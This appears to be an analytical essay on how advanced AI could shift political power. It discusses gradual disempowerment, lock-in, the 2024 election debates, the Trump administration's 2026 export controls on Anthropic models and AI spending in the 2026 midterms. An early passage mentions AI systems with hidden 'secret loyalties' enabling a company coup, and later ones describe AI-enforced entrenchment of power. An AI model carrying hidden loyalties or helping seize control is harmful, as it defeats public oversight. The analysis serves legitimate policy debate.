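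Oversight can also shift power without spreading it. Hadshar gave the example of audits for secret loyalties, which would make it harder for a company to stage a coup but would also stop a well-meaning company from adding a way to switch off systems that a government was abusing. Government supervision of AI companies could also concentrate power in the government. Fisher notes that direct control of AI would give a government a great deal of help in seizing power, unlike rules about rivers or speed limits.

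So it matters a lot whom the inspectors answer to. An audit office that reports only to the president adds to the power it ought to restrain. If it also reports to Congress and the courts, an abusive president has to defeat several institutions at once.

### Losing influence without a coup

Citizens might also lose control even if every law stayed in force. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far. For example, consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and consumers have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work.

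States need people to pay taxes, serve in the police and army, and write and apply the law. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly's argument that this need pushed rulers to become more responsive. A government that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. If AI produced most economic output, the state could fund itself by taxing AI companies and lose little money by neglecting everyone else.

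The closest existing case is the rentier state, a government that lives on oil or similar income. Such governments can ignore most of their citizens as long as they pay off the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by AI to have similar freedom, along with much better surveillance.

When Qureshi objected that Americans would never let anyone take away their vote, Hadshar agreed. In the scenario she described, elections continue. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with help from AI systems made by large technology companies, so the candidates tend to approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who offers the most generous payments wins. People are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and, according to the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, also shape the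 public's ideals.

Kulveit and colleagues raise a serious problem with treating a basic income as the complete answer to automation. If the state supports everyone, it gains economic leverage over its citizens while they lose their leverage over it. The size of the payment would then matter less than whether the government could cut it without risk to itself.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI systems owning assets, and progressive taxes on AI revenue that would partly pay for human participation in important sectors. They also want faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that argue for a person's interests, and statistics that track how many major decisions people still make. Collecting these statistics is cheap and could start immediately. Without them, a country might not notice decisions shifting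 from people to AI until most of the shift had happened, because crime could be falling and incomes rising the whole time.

Kulveit and colleagues expect restrictions on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more profit a rule sacrifices, the stronger a company's reason to evade it, and a country that keeps people in charge might fall behind countries that don't. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the whole process. They want to start early because companies enriched by automation would spend some of the money on lobbying against restraint, while workers would be losing the ability to strike.

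Some of the evidence that democracy depends on the state's need for its people is historical. In 80,000 Hours' *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy*, Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, says that ordinary people had almost no control over their governments for most of history, and that liberal democracy emerged around the time of the Industrial Revolution. According to the show notes, this is probably no coincidence. Kulveit and colleagues add the examples of South Korea and Taiwan, where governments invested in education and became democratic about two generations later.

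Other cases fit less well. India gave every adult the vote in its first general election, in 1951–52, when most of its people were farmers and most could not read. Ideas and political movements clearly have some influence too. The need for citizens' labour is probably only one of the things that make democracy stable, so ending that need would weaken democracy, but nobody can estimate by how much.

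*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that gradual accounts like this one also assume AI progresses without interruption while people slowly lose influence. Yet mass unemployment would give tens of millions of voters a grievance while elections still worked, and they might stop the process or at least slow it. Hadshar allows for something like this, since AI could help large numbers of people organise and bargain more effectively than ever. Whether voters act in time may depend on whether they are poor and angry or, as in her scenario, fairly comfortable.

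### Why the outcome might last

Both routes would matter much more if the next generation could not reverse them, and MacAskill explains in his essay on path-dependence why it might not be able to. He uses the definition of lock-in from the 2022 paper by Finnveden and colleagues, in which a feature of society is locked in when uncertainty about its long-run form falls sharply. Under this definition, a society can be locked in and still change. If China or the United States came to dominate the world, for example, its government might change a good deal over the following centuries, but which country won would still have affected what was likely to happen.

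Past rulers lost control because they died, their heirs wanted something else, their subordinates rebelled, new technology upset their plans, or foreigners beat them. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could remove all of these causes. A dominant government could train an AI to enforce its constitution and put it in charge of all police and military machines. The government would store copies of the AI in several places and regularly consult the original to check that later versions had not drifted. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means instead of relying on the Supreme Court to interpret it. Rulers might also live indefinitely, or design new minds that approved of them.

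A government wouldn't need all of this on the first day. If it were secure for 10 years, it could use that time to become secure for another 20, then 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. It works only if the risk of losing power shrinks at each stage. If the government has a 90% chance of getting through every stage, it has a 59% chance of surviving the first five, which cover 310 years, and it will almost certainly fall in the end. If the chance of failure starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. Better surveillance and forecasting might well reduce the risk that fast, but doing so is much harder than staying in power for the first decade.

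MacAskill estimates that about a third of the variance in how good or bad the long-run future could be will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal judgement with no model behind it, but if it is even roughly right, political choices made before 2100 have unusually large stakes.

### Do early institutions survive a change this large?

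MacAskill's most encouraging example of an institution outlasting upheaval is the US Constitution. The founders wrote liberal values into it, and those values have survived in recognisable form through industrialisation, a civil war and two world wars. If the United States builds superintelligence first and bases new institutions on those values, the founders will have influenced the very distant future.

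But the American constitution is an example that succeeded. France adopted its first written constitution in 1791 and is now on its fifth republic. The American constitution also changed a great deal. It originally protected slavery, and later generations had to fight to remove those protections.

Kulveit and colleagues mention a case on the other side, taken from the writer Beren Millidge. English landowners began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs, which suggests that today's owners may not keep their power either. Yet Parliament, which the landowners had dominated, survived and gradually let in the people who displaced them. If that pattern held for AI, rules about how power changes hands might last longer than any particular distribution of wealth.

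Norway is a closer comparison to a state that no longer needs its taxpayers. It was already a stable democracy when companies found large oil fields off its coast in 1969, and it has remained one. Many countries that had oil money before they had democracy are not stable democracies. This supports the claim that the institutions a country already has are decisive, but only partly, because Norway still depends on its citizens' work and taxes.

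Attempts to entrench power by force have a mixed record. MacAskill lists several to show how often rulers try. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade that killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of a dissident Christian sect, and by 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. Mary I burned Protestants to make England Catholic again, but Elizabeth I reversed her policy within a few years. Pol Pot's regime in Cambodia lasted less than four years. Hadshar attributes the fall of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union partly to rival powers, which conquered one and outperformed the other. A single world government would have no such rivals, so these failures are weaker evidence about how it would fare than they appear.

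All of this evidence comes from a handful of cases in societies that still needed human labour. Nobody has seen what happens to an institution when that need disappears. The case for lock-in therefore depends mainly on whether machines could enforce rules as reliably as MacAskill describes, which is a technical question we can't answer from history.

The idea that institutions decide the result is also in tension with the account of gradual disempowerment. If states gave people rights because they needed them, a bill of rights passed in 2027 will not restrain a state that needs nobody in 2047. But if written rules can restrain such a state, citizens have less to fear from losing their economic value. Rules that change who physically controls the machines avoid this dilemma. Giving the courts their own AI systems, or splitting command of automated forces between several bodies, leaves some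 people with the means to resist later, which a declaration of principles mostly doesn't do.

Early rules can be useful without lasting for centuries, as long as they are in force when they are needed. A rule adopted in 2027 with a 5% chance each year of repeal or neglect has a 57% chance of still working in 2038, Ord's median date for transformative AI. Plenty of laws last that long. In the formula for a policy's value, such a rule has a V1 well above its V0, because it is worth little if AI disappoints and possibly an enormous amount if it doesn't.

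### A truce on everything else

In *The realpolitik AI*, a chapter of *Liberty by Design*, Fisher calls for a political ceasefire in which politicians set aside every fight except the one over checks on power. He argues that people can return to their old quarrels if democracy survives, but will have lost those as well if it doesn't.

A truce on other issues works only if people can set them aside without affecting who ends up controlling AI. Abortion, as a question of policy, probably meets that condition, but most of what Fisher discusses does not. He describes American dockworkers holding up the automation of ports while China automates nearly all of its own, which makes a labour dispute part of the competition over AI. He also imagines a government responding to a public backlash against unemployment by halting automation in private companies, while automating the army and the civil service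 to save money. Voters get their jobs back and pay lower taxes, but the president now runs a state that no longer depends on human officials. A truce on employment policy would stop people from arguing about one of the likelier ways to lose the checks on power it is meant to protect.

Tax policy is also hard to separate from checks on power, because it partly determines how much a government needs its citizens. A government funded by a few AI companies has different incentives from one that taxes millions of workers. Energy policy determines where data centres can be built. Even abortion is hard to separate in practice, because voters choose one senator to vote on abortion, judges and executive power.

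A truce would also favour people who like existing law, because it would leave that law in place. The effects of a law can still change without any new legislation. A benefit fixed in dollars loses about a quarter of its value over ten years of 3% inflation, so a truce on welfare would gradually cut such benefits. People who need help now would get less of it for the sake of a safeguard against a danger that may arrive much later or never.

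Fisher's programme for AI is politically contentious too. He wants a modernised military to keep the United States the dominant superpower, and he wants the country to treat the race with China as existential while looking for ways to reduce tension. Defence contractors would profit from that. Fisher praises advocates of an AI pause for their clarity, but they could hardly accept a truce on these terms, and neither could most pacifists.

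Keeping both sides to the bargain would be harder still. If one party stops campaigning on tax and the other carries on, the second party gets its tax policy. The truce also has no natural end. Fisher wrote in 2025 that a society of humans and machines would arrive in a few years, and a truce of that length is imaginable. But Ord's 80% range for transformative AI runs to a century, and no party would stop campaigning on pensions for that long.

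Fisher is more convincing when he says that hardly anyone wants a president with unlimited power. Political opponents can agree on a rule about who commands automated forces while disagreeing about everything else, much as the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms treaties during the Cold War. The rule would protect each party against the other's next president, so both would have a reason to keep it even without goodwill.

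## The 2024 US presidential election: does it matter who governs while AI advances?

A law about who commands automated forces binds every president, but presidents also make many decisions about AI that no law covers. In 2024, some people who expected AGI within a few years concluded that the contest between Vice President Kamala Harris and Donald Trump mattered far more than an ordinary election, though they disagreed about whom to support. Trump won, and some of their predictions can be checked against his government's treatment of AI companies.

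### The AI risk case for Harris

In August 2024, a group of volunteers, many of them from AI safety circles, published *The case for contributing to the 2024 US election* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Their main objection to Trump was his attempt to overturn the 2020 election, and AI was one of several others. OpenAI's Sam Altman had spoken of transformative AI in four or five years and Dario Amodei of human-level AI in two, so the next president might well be in office when it arrived. The group estimated that donations to help Harris would do at least five times as much good as donations to the top-ranked charities of GiveWell, a charity evaluator. They added that most other projects could wait three months, but the election result could not be changed after 5 November.

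In September the group revised its case for readers worried about AI. It assumed that $2,000 would gain Harris one net vote in a swing state, so $10 million would gain her about 5,000 votes. Polls suggested a close race, and Pennsylvania had a 35% chance of deciding it. After allowing for money spent in states where a vote was less likely to matter, the group estimated that $10 million would raise Harris's chance of winning by 0.16 percentage points, with a range of 0.11 to 0.46.

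The volunteers then estimated how much a Harris victory would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something about as bad and as permanent). They gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving before 2032. If it did, they put the risk at 30% under Harris and 35% under Trump. A quarter of that five-point gap is 1.25 points, which they doubled to 2.5 to cover other dangers, such as nuclear war and AI that arrived later. A $10 million donation would therefore reduce the risk by 0.16% of 2.5 points, or about one chance in 25,000.

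The first half of this calculation uses polls and experiments on voter turnout. The second half depends on the five-point gap, which the group admitted was guesswork. If the gap were one point, the direct benefit from AI would fall to a quarter of a point, and if Trump were the safer president, the donation would increase the risk. One reader said their own guess could easily go either way. The group did cite a March 2024 survey in which 26 specialists in AI safety and governance compared a Biden victory with a Trump one. On average, they valued the future 25% more highly under Biden, though the median was 9%. The sample was small, and people in the field mostly lean Democratic.

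The 25% also covers years after the winner's term ends. If AGI were equally likely in each year from 2025 to 2031, a little over two-fifths of that probability would fall in those later years. The 2024 vote would still influence them somewhat, through laws, judges and the next election, but less than the full gap implies.

Trump won Pennsylvania by about 120,000 votes, so another 5,000 for Harris would have made no difference. That result is consistent with the estimate, which gave the donation a 99.8% chance of changing nothing. Part of the case for donating didn't depend on AGI. The volunteers calculated that each dollar donated would produce $2.60 of expected government spending on global health, because Biden had asked Congress for $4.4 billion a year more than Trump had.

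A deeper disagreement was about democracy. The volunteers thought a president who wanted power for himself would be dangerous in charge of AGI. One reader replied that a more authoritarian America could stop AI more easily, since fewer people would have to agree. On this view, checks and balances shield AI companies from regulation as well as protecting citizens from a president.

Thomas Friedman made a similar argument to a much larger audience in a New York Times column, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *A Harris presidency Is the only way to stay ahead of AI* (2024). He thought AGI was likely within four years, whereas the volunteers gave it a 25% chance in about seven. He wanted a president who could assemble a global coalition to govern machines more intelligent than people, and he considered Trump intellectually and temperamentally unsuited to the task. His adviser on the subject,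 the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, was a little more cautious. He said AGI might well arrive in three to five years, so the next president would probably have to deal with it and the one after certainly would.

Friedman treated Trump's tariffs on cars and toys as a distraction from AI. He also borrowed a version of the solution argument from Tony Blair, that voters will not accept higher taxes and only technology can give them the public services they expect. Scientific American's *AI in the Election Is about More Than Just Misinformation* (2024) argued more modestly that the winner could have a huge impact on how AI affected American life, because AI policy was already overdue. This claim didn't depend on AGI.

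### The effective altruist case for Trump

An economist who had sat on the AI policy committee of Project 2025, a conservative plan for a second Trump term, addressed the same community. He proposed to count only what the election could change. He set abortion aside, even though it was decisive for many voters, because the Supreme Court had already overturned the constitutional right to it and Harris could not simply restore it. He also set aside Trump's character, except where it would affect results.

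Most of his case was about economic growth. He cited an estimate that the drug price controls passed under Biden would mean 135 fewer new medicines by 2039, and he thought Harris's plan to cap rent increases would reduce the housing supply. The part about AI was fairly short, even though he wrote that the next president's response to transformative AI could easily outweigh everything else he had discussed.

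He argued that the Democratic Party is a coalition of groups that want specific benefits, while the Republican Party is held together by ideology. Because the risks of AGI were still mostly theoretical, no large group was demanding protection from them, so he thought a party guided by ideas might respond better. He expected Democrats to concentrate on bias and to defend existing institutions against the changes AI would require. His example was Operation Warp Speed, Trump's programme to develop Covid vaccines, which no lobby had requested. Friedman cited the same programme against Trump, because Trump had sped up the vaccine and then encouraged doubts about it when conservatives objected. One vaccine programme is weak evidence for either argument about AGI.

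Readers objected that he had left out factory farming and had said little about global health, where Trump had reduced funding for PEPFAR, the American programme against HIV abroad. The volunteers supporting Harris compared the candidates on AI, pandemics, aid, climate, nuclear weapons and farm animals, but not on housing policy or abortion. Each side mostly left out issues on which its own candidate would have looked worse to these readers.

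Both sides used short timelines to raise the stakes, but short timelines don't determine which candidate is the better choice. If AGI before 2032 were twice as likely, the volunteers' 1.25 points in favour of Harris would become 2.5. Someone who thought Trump was five points safer would also double their figure, but in Trump's favour.

### If AI moves too fast for governments

Another argument is that neither candidate would have mattered, because takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, could be too fast for the government to respond. If AI systems took over AI research and did it ten times as fast, a year of progress would take about five weeks, which is often less time than Congress needs to schedule a hearing. By the time the president understood what was happening, the company that built the systems might already have a superintelligence, and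 its chief executive would matter more than anyone in Washington.

V1 in the formula for a policy's value would then be close to zero for the choice of president, no matter how large it was for the choice of chief executive. That would be a serious problem for both 2024 cases.

Seth Herd disputes this in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*. He compares this view to the despair some people felt in January 2020 because governments were ignoring Covid. He argues that politicians rarely extrapolate trends but respond strongly once a danger is obvious, and that national security officials are paid to look for dangers before then. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the virus had spread around the world by the time most governments acted.

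A stronger reply is that a president can act without waiting for Congress. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 legal memorandum, lists powers that existing laws provide. The most useful is probably the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. Biden's 2023 order on AI used it to make companies report on their training of powerful models and the results of safety tests. Such reports matter a great deal in a fast takeoff, because a government has to know about a project before it can stop it.

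The same act lets a president put government contracts first and allocate materials, services and facilities. LawAI suggests that a president could in theory reserve scarce chips for companies that met safety conditions, or order other companies to work on something less dangerous. This would be a more aggressive use of the law than any before. A less coercive section protects companies from antitrust suits over voluntary agreements that the president approves, which could include one to slow the growth of training runs.

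Export controls are easier to use. The law defines an export so broadly that showing controlled software to a foreigner inside the United States can count as one. If a model becomes subject to controls, a company with foreign users and engineers may therefore have to stop offering it altogether. The main gap is freely downloadable software, which these rules generally don't cover, so they would do little about a model that its developer had already published.

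Courts and Congress still limit these powers. LawAI's short answer is that a president could not create a full licensing system without new legislation. The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* recalls that the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry during the Korean War because Congress had not approved it. The article proposes an emergency order that would expire after a year unless renewed. A court might eventually strike down an order against an AI company, but if a takeoff lasted only weeks, an order that stood for a month could last long enough to achieve its purpose.

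### What the Trump administration did

At first the administration did roughly what both sides had expected and repealed Biden's order. It also pushed for less state regulation. Quartz (2026) reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to pass federal AI rules that would override state laws, though several states continued with their own laws.

By then the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms and threatened to use the Defense Production Act if he did not. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) argues that if the government demanded the existing model without the contractual restrictions, the law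 was unclear but arguably on its side. He thinks forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be much harder to defend, since the company would have to make a new product and perhaps express values it rejected. He adds that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change the company's behaviour.

The threat didn't work on Anthropic, and the Pentagon then blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (2026) discusses the blacklisting alongside the government's purchase of enough Intel stock to become Intel's largest shareholder. A federal judge granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in the dispute on 26 March, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*.

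After Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, in April, the administration became much more active. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Commerce Department test their powerful models, and that companies were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. TechRadar's *The Trump White House is ready to regulate AI* interpreted it as more or less requiring companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for 30 days before release, but the order states that it creates no mandatory licence.

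Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Substack essay *The Captured Exception* describes the order as a one-page letter that required a licence before any foreign national could access the models. The order came three days after Anthropic released them, and by midnight the company had switched both off worldwide because it saw no other way to comply. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared it for a broad launch.

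*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without authority from Congress. The think tank is critical of Trump, but its main complaint would apply to any president. In August the administration finalised a "voluntary framework" for AI companies and reportedly declined to publish it. The think tank points out that a government with secret rules could give its own party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other.

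The speed of the June letter is the most important fact for the argument about fast takeoff. A president removed two leading models from the market in a day, without a vote or a hearing. But officials knew what to stop because Anthropic had publicly released those models. A company that used a model only for its own research would have nothing to release, and a review 30 days before launch might come after the decisive progress. The president therefore has a good chance of affecting a takeoff that lasts a year and produces visible products, but a much smaller chance of affecting one that lasts a few weeks inside one company.

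### Which predictions held

The volunteers correctly predicted that Trump would repeal Biden's order and that he would act more freely than Harris on measures most politicians would consider too radical. They had listed this freedom as one of his advantages. They also expected him to use AI policy for political ends. The Anthropic dispute is some evidence of that, although the Pentagon had a policy reason for wanting fewer restrictions, and a preliminary injunction doesn't settle the case.

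The volunteers' worry that Trump would simply adopt the views of donors opposed to AI safety was too pessimistic, at least for 2026. According to the Center for American Progress, Biden's order placed only two main kinds of requirement on AI and cloud companies, and both were small compared with what Trump's officials later built. The volunteers had allowed for this, writing that Trump could swing towards concern about AI and that his results would be more variable.

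The economist's prediction that Trump's circle would take advanced AI seriously looks fairly accurate, though his explanation is less convincing. He expected Republicans to reach sound policy through conservative principles, but the administration intervened after a specific model alarmed it, through private requests, threats and a letter to one company. Just Security (2026) describes the June order as typical of how Trump governs, through alliances with business leaders and control over goods, money and information.

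Friedman was right that AI would demand a great deal of the next president's attention. It is still unclear whether AGI will arrive before January 2029 and whether he was right about a coalition. Trump met G7 leaders and the heads of AI companies at Évian in June 2026, but a meeting falls well short of the shared rules on machine ethics that Friedman wanted.

The view that concentrated power could restrain AI also has some support, since one department stopped two models in a day. But a president with that much power can also easily demand more dangerous uses of AI. A few months earlier, the same administration had tried to remove a company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

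None of this shows what Harris would have done. Mythos would probably have alarmed her officials too, and the Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have taken similar action against it. Just Security notes that the methods behind the June order are much older than Trump's presidency. Harris seems less likely to have blacklisted a company for refusing to help with mass surveillance, but that is a guess about her character, like the guesses people made in 2024. Different advisers, lobbyists and opponents in Congress might also have weakened her policies.

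Even the arrival of AGI would barely test the volunteers' estimate. Suppose it arrived under Trump and no catastrophe followed. Someone who had put the risk at 35% would have given that outcome a 65% chance, and someone who had put it at 30% would have given it a 70% chance. The good outcome would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower estimate, and nobody would see how the same years would have gone under Harris.

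### The case for the 2028 primaries

Herd wants people who worry about AI to start working on the next election early. The public already dislikes AI, so he expects both nominees to promise caution whether or not they mean it. That would leave voters little choice on AI in the general election, so the real choice would come in the primaries. He thinks a sincerely concerned president could slow development and impose safety measures, and he cites forecasts that put much of the probability of AGI in the 2029–2033 term. If AGI arrives nearer Ord's median of 2038, the 2028 winner would matter less, but could still write the rules a successor inherits.

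A commenter asked which plausible candidates care about extinction from AI and would avoid an arms race. Another replied with a list based on prediction markets.

| Possible candidate | Chance of becoming president | Position on AI |
|---|---|---|
| JD Vance | 22% | Expects AI to be very important, but has tended to dismiss safety concerns |
| Marco Rubio | 13% | Has said almost nothing about it |
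| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | 13% | Proposes a moratorium on data centres, but calls AI a bubble |
| Jon Ossoff | 11% | Wants mandatory screening of DNA orders to prevent AI-assisted bioweapons |
| Gavin Newsom | 9% | Vetoed a state AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a weaker one in 2025 |

Nobody on the list clearly meets both conditions. Ocasio-Cortez would probably slow AI the most, yet she seems to have the lowest opinion of its capabilities, so people willing to restrain AI aren't always concerned about superintelligence. Herd answers that there is still time to find or persuade candidates. The second commenter doubts that an outsider could win, since the markets give at least an 80% chance that one of some 10 to 20 leading contenders will, but agrees that those contenders could learn a lot about AI in two years.

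The objection that AI isn't a priority for voters is harder to answer. One critic points out that AI didn't register among voters' most important issues in a recent poll, and expects arguments about immigration to overshadow even job losses from AI. He adds that every successful politician has learned to ignore the many groups who believe their own issue is the greatest threat to the country. He recommends campaigning on harm that has already happened, such as discrimination by AI hiring tools, because people outside the field can't easily tell a true warning of catastrophe from a false one.

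Herd concedes that he should have made his claim more conditional. If AI keeps advancing, people may suddenly start to care about it, as they did about Covid, and even a few per cent of voters could change what candidates say and whom they hire. He thinks such concern could matter even if party leaders effectively choose the nominee, because they can become worried too. He also accepts that a president who takes control of AI might concentrate power, but argues that the government will notice AI's potential anyway, so voters should want someone trustworthy in charge when it does.

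His plan depends on voters being able to tell which candidates are sincere, and the last election suggests this is hard. Trump campaigned on repealing Biden's fairly light AI rules, but less than two years after he took office, his officials were deciding when companies could release their models. A primary voter in 2028 might learn more from how a candidate has handled earlier emergencies and which advisers they have hired than from their promises about AI.

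## The 2026 midterm elections: AI as an ordinary political issue

AI was a live issue in American elections well before 2028. On 3 November 2026 Americans elected the whole House of Representatives and 35 of the 100 senators, after both the AI industry and its critics had spent heavily on the campaign. Democrats took control of both chambers, and anger over AI data centres was probably a secondary cause. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, gives that anger some of the credit, but CBS News (2026) describes the election as clearly a referendum on Trump. Most voters in its exit poll thought his tariffs had hurt the economy and that attacking Iran was the wrong decision. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) also focuses on voters' exhaustion with the president.

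### Two networks with opposite aims

Most of the AI money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with around $100 million. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the group wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, is another of its largest donors.

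Public First started some months later to oppose it and wants stricter AI rules. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead Public First. Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, so neither belongs to a party.

Reporters often describe the contest as OpenAI against Anthropic, which is roughly right about the donors but too neat. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to an associated nonprofit, on the condition that none of it went to elections. (Such a condition has limited force, since a nonprofit with its other costs covered can leave the election work to other donors.)

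| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One light federal framework that overrides state laws | Stricter safeguards |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided just after the election | 10 of 17 |
| Average per candidate | About $1.1 million | About $3.7 million |

The spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit, which takes Public First's total from the group itself. The spending adds up to at least $117 million, but an independent tracker that Stan cites found $79 million spent on 68 House and Senate seats. Part of the difference is probably spending on state contests, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future put into Florida's race for governor. Even the higher figure is well below the $445 million that Elon Musk spent on the election and the $166 million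 from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC.

### Why win rates mislead

Candidates backed by Leading the Future won 85% of their races and those backed by Public First won 59%, but this doesn't show that Leading the Future had more influence. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning anyway and eight who each have a 50% chance. Even if its money has no effect, it can expect about 43 of the 48 to win. That is 90%, slightly higher than Leading the Future's rate.

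Leading the Future favoured safe seats. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on candidates whom forecasters expected to win. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future and its allies then spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

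The super PACs look less successful when measured by dollars instead of seats. *Election results*, from White's tracker, combines AI and cryptocurrency money and reviews the primaries for 88 seats. The super PACs got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91%, but 28% of their money went to the losing side. They lost some of the races they cared about most, and Public First spent nearly a quarter of its total on one losing candidate.

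The losses are no better as a measure of influence. Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, but so did many Republicans who received no AI money. The South Carolina result suggests that $4.8 million couldn't stop a national swing, but it doesn't show that the money backfired.

A safe seat can also have a hard-fought primary. Public First spent over $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, survive a challenge from the left in March. Her seat looks like an easy win in November's figures, but the money may have mattered a good deal in the primary.

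Electing a candidate also doesn't guarantee their vote. Byron Donalds won in Florida with Leading the Future's help and then supported state AI regulation, which its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails". Donors may be satisfied if lawmakers return their calls, and helping candidates who are certain to win is a cheap way to achieve that.

### The Bores primary

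Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He then ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the party's June primary effectively chose its representative.

Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Using federal records, Sledge puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries nationwide.

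Bores came second to Micah Lasher. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, attribute his defeat to Big Tech's money, but the AI network supporting him spent nearly twice as much as the one attacking him. Nobody knows how he would have done if neither network had spent anything. It is also unclear what Leading the Future's spending achieved, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too.

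Its aim may have been to frighten other politicians. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said the group wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether. State legislators considering an AI bill now know that sponsoring one could bring $8 million of hostile advertising. But they can look at Scott Wiener, who wrote California's main AI safety bills, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, as well as at Bores. Wiener and Rutinel both won seats in Congress with help from Public First.

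The victory also hurt Leading the Future in other ways. OpenAI's employees objected strongly, and Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, distanced himself from it in October and said he would not give again. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Both networks largely stopped directly supporting candidates in the general election, and Sledge thinks this one primary may have pushed the industry out of public view.

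### How much voters cared

In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, a figure people quote as evidence that AI had become a leading issue. The article doesn't name the poll, but it is almost certainly the CBS one. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives the share as over half, and adds that data centres were not the most crucial issue. CBS also refers to "AI data centers", which is much narrower than AI, so the figure would include voters worried only about noise from a nearby data centre.

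Other polls make AI look less important. In October, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported that AI came eleventh among 16 issues rated by voters. In an AP-NORC poll of registered voters the same month, AI laws ranked well below the cost of living and slightly below the budget deficit as a priority for the next Congress (KSAT, *Voters prioritize costs and Iran over investigating Trump for next Congress*, 2026). In July, the Pew Research Center had asked voters which issue they most wanted candidates to talk about. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Oliphant, 2026) lists answers given by as few as 4%, and AI isn't among them.

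| Poll | Question | Result for AI | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS exit poll | How big a factor was it in your vote? | 56% crucial or major (AI data centres) | Not data centres |
| Pew, October | How important is each of 16 issues? | 44% very important | Economy, 84% |
| AP-NORC, October | Should it be a high priority for Congress? | About 40% | Cost of living, about 80% |
| Pew, July | What should candidates talk about most? | Not among the listed answers | Economy, 29% |
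| NBC exit poll | Which of six issues matters most? | Not offered | Economy, 39% |

These results are compatible because a voter can call several issues major factors but can rank only one first. Suppose 60 of 100 voters care most about prices and third most about AI, while the other 40 care most about democracy and not at all about AI. In a poll, 60% would say AI was a major factor, but none would name it as the most important issue.

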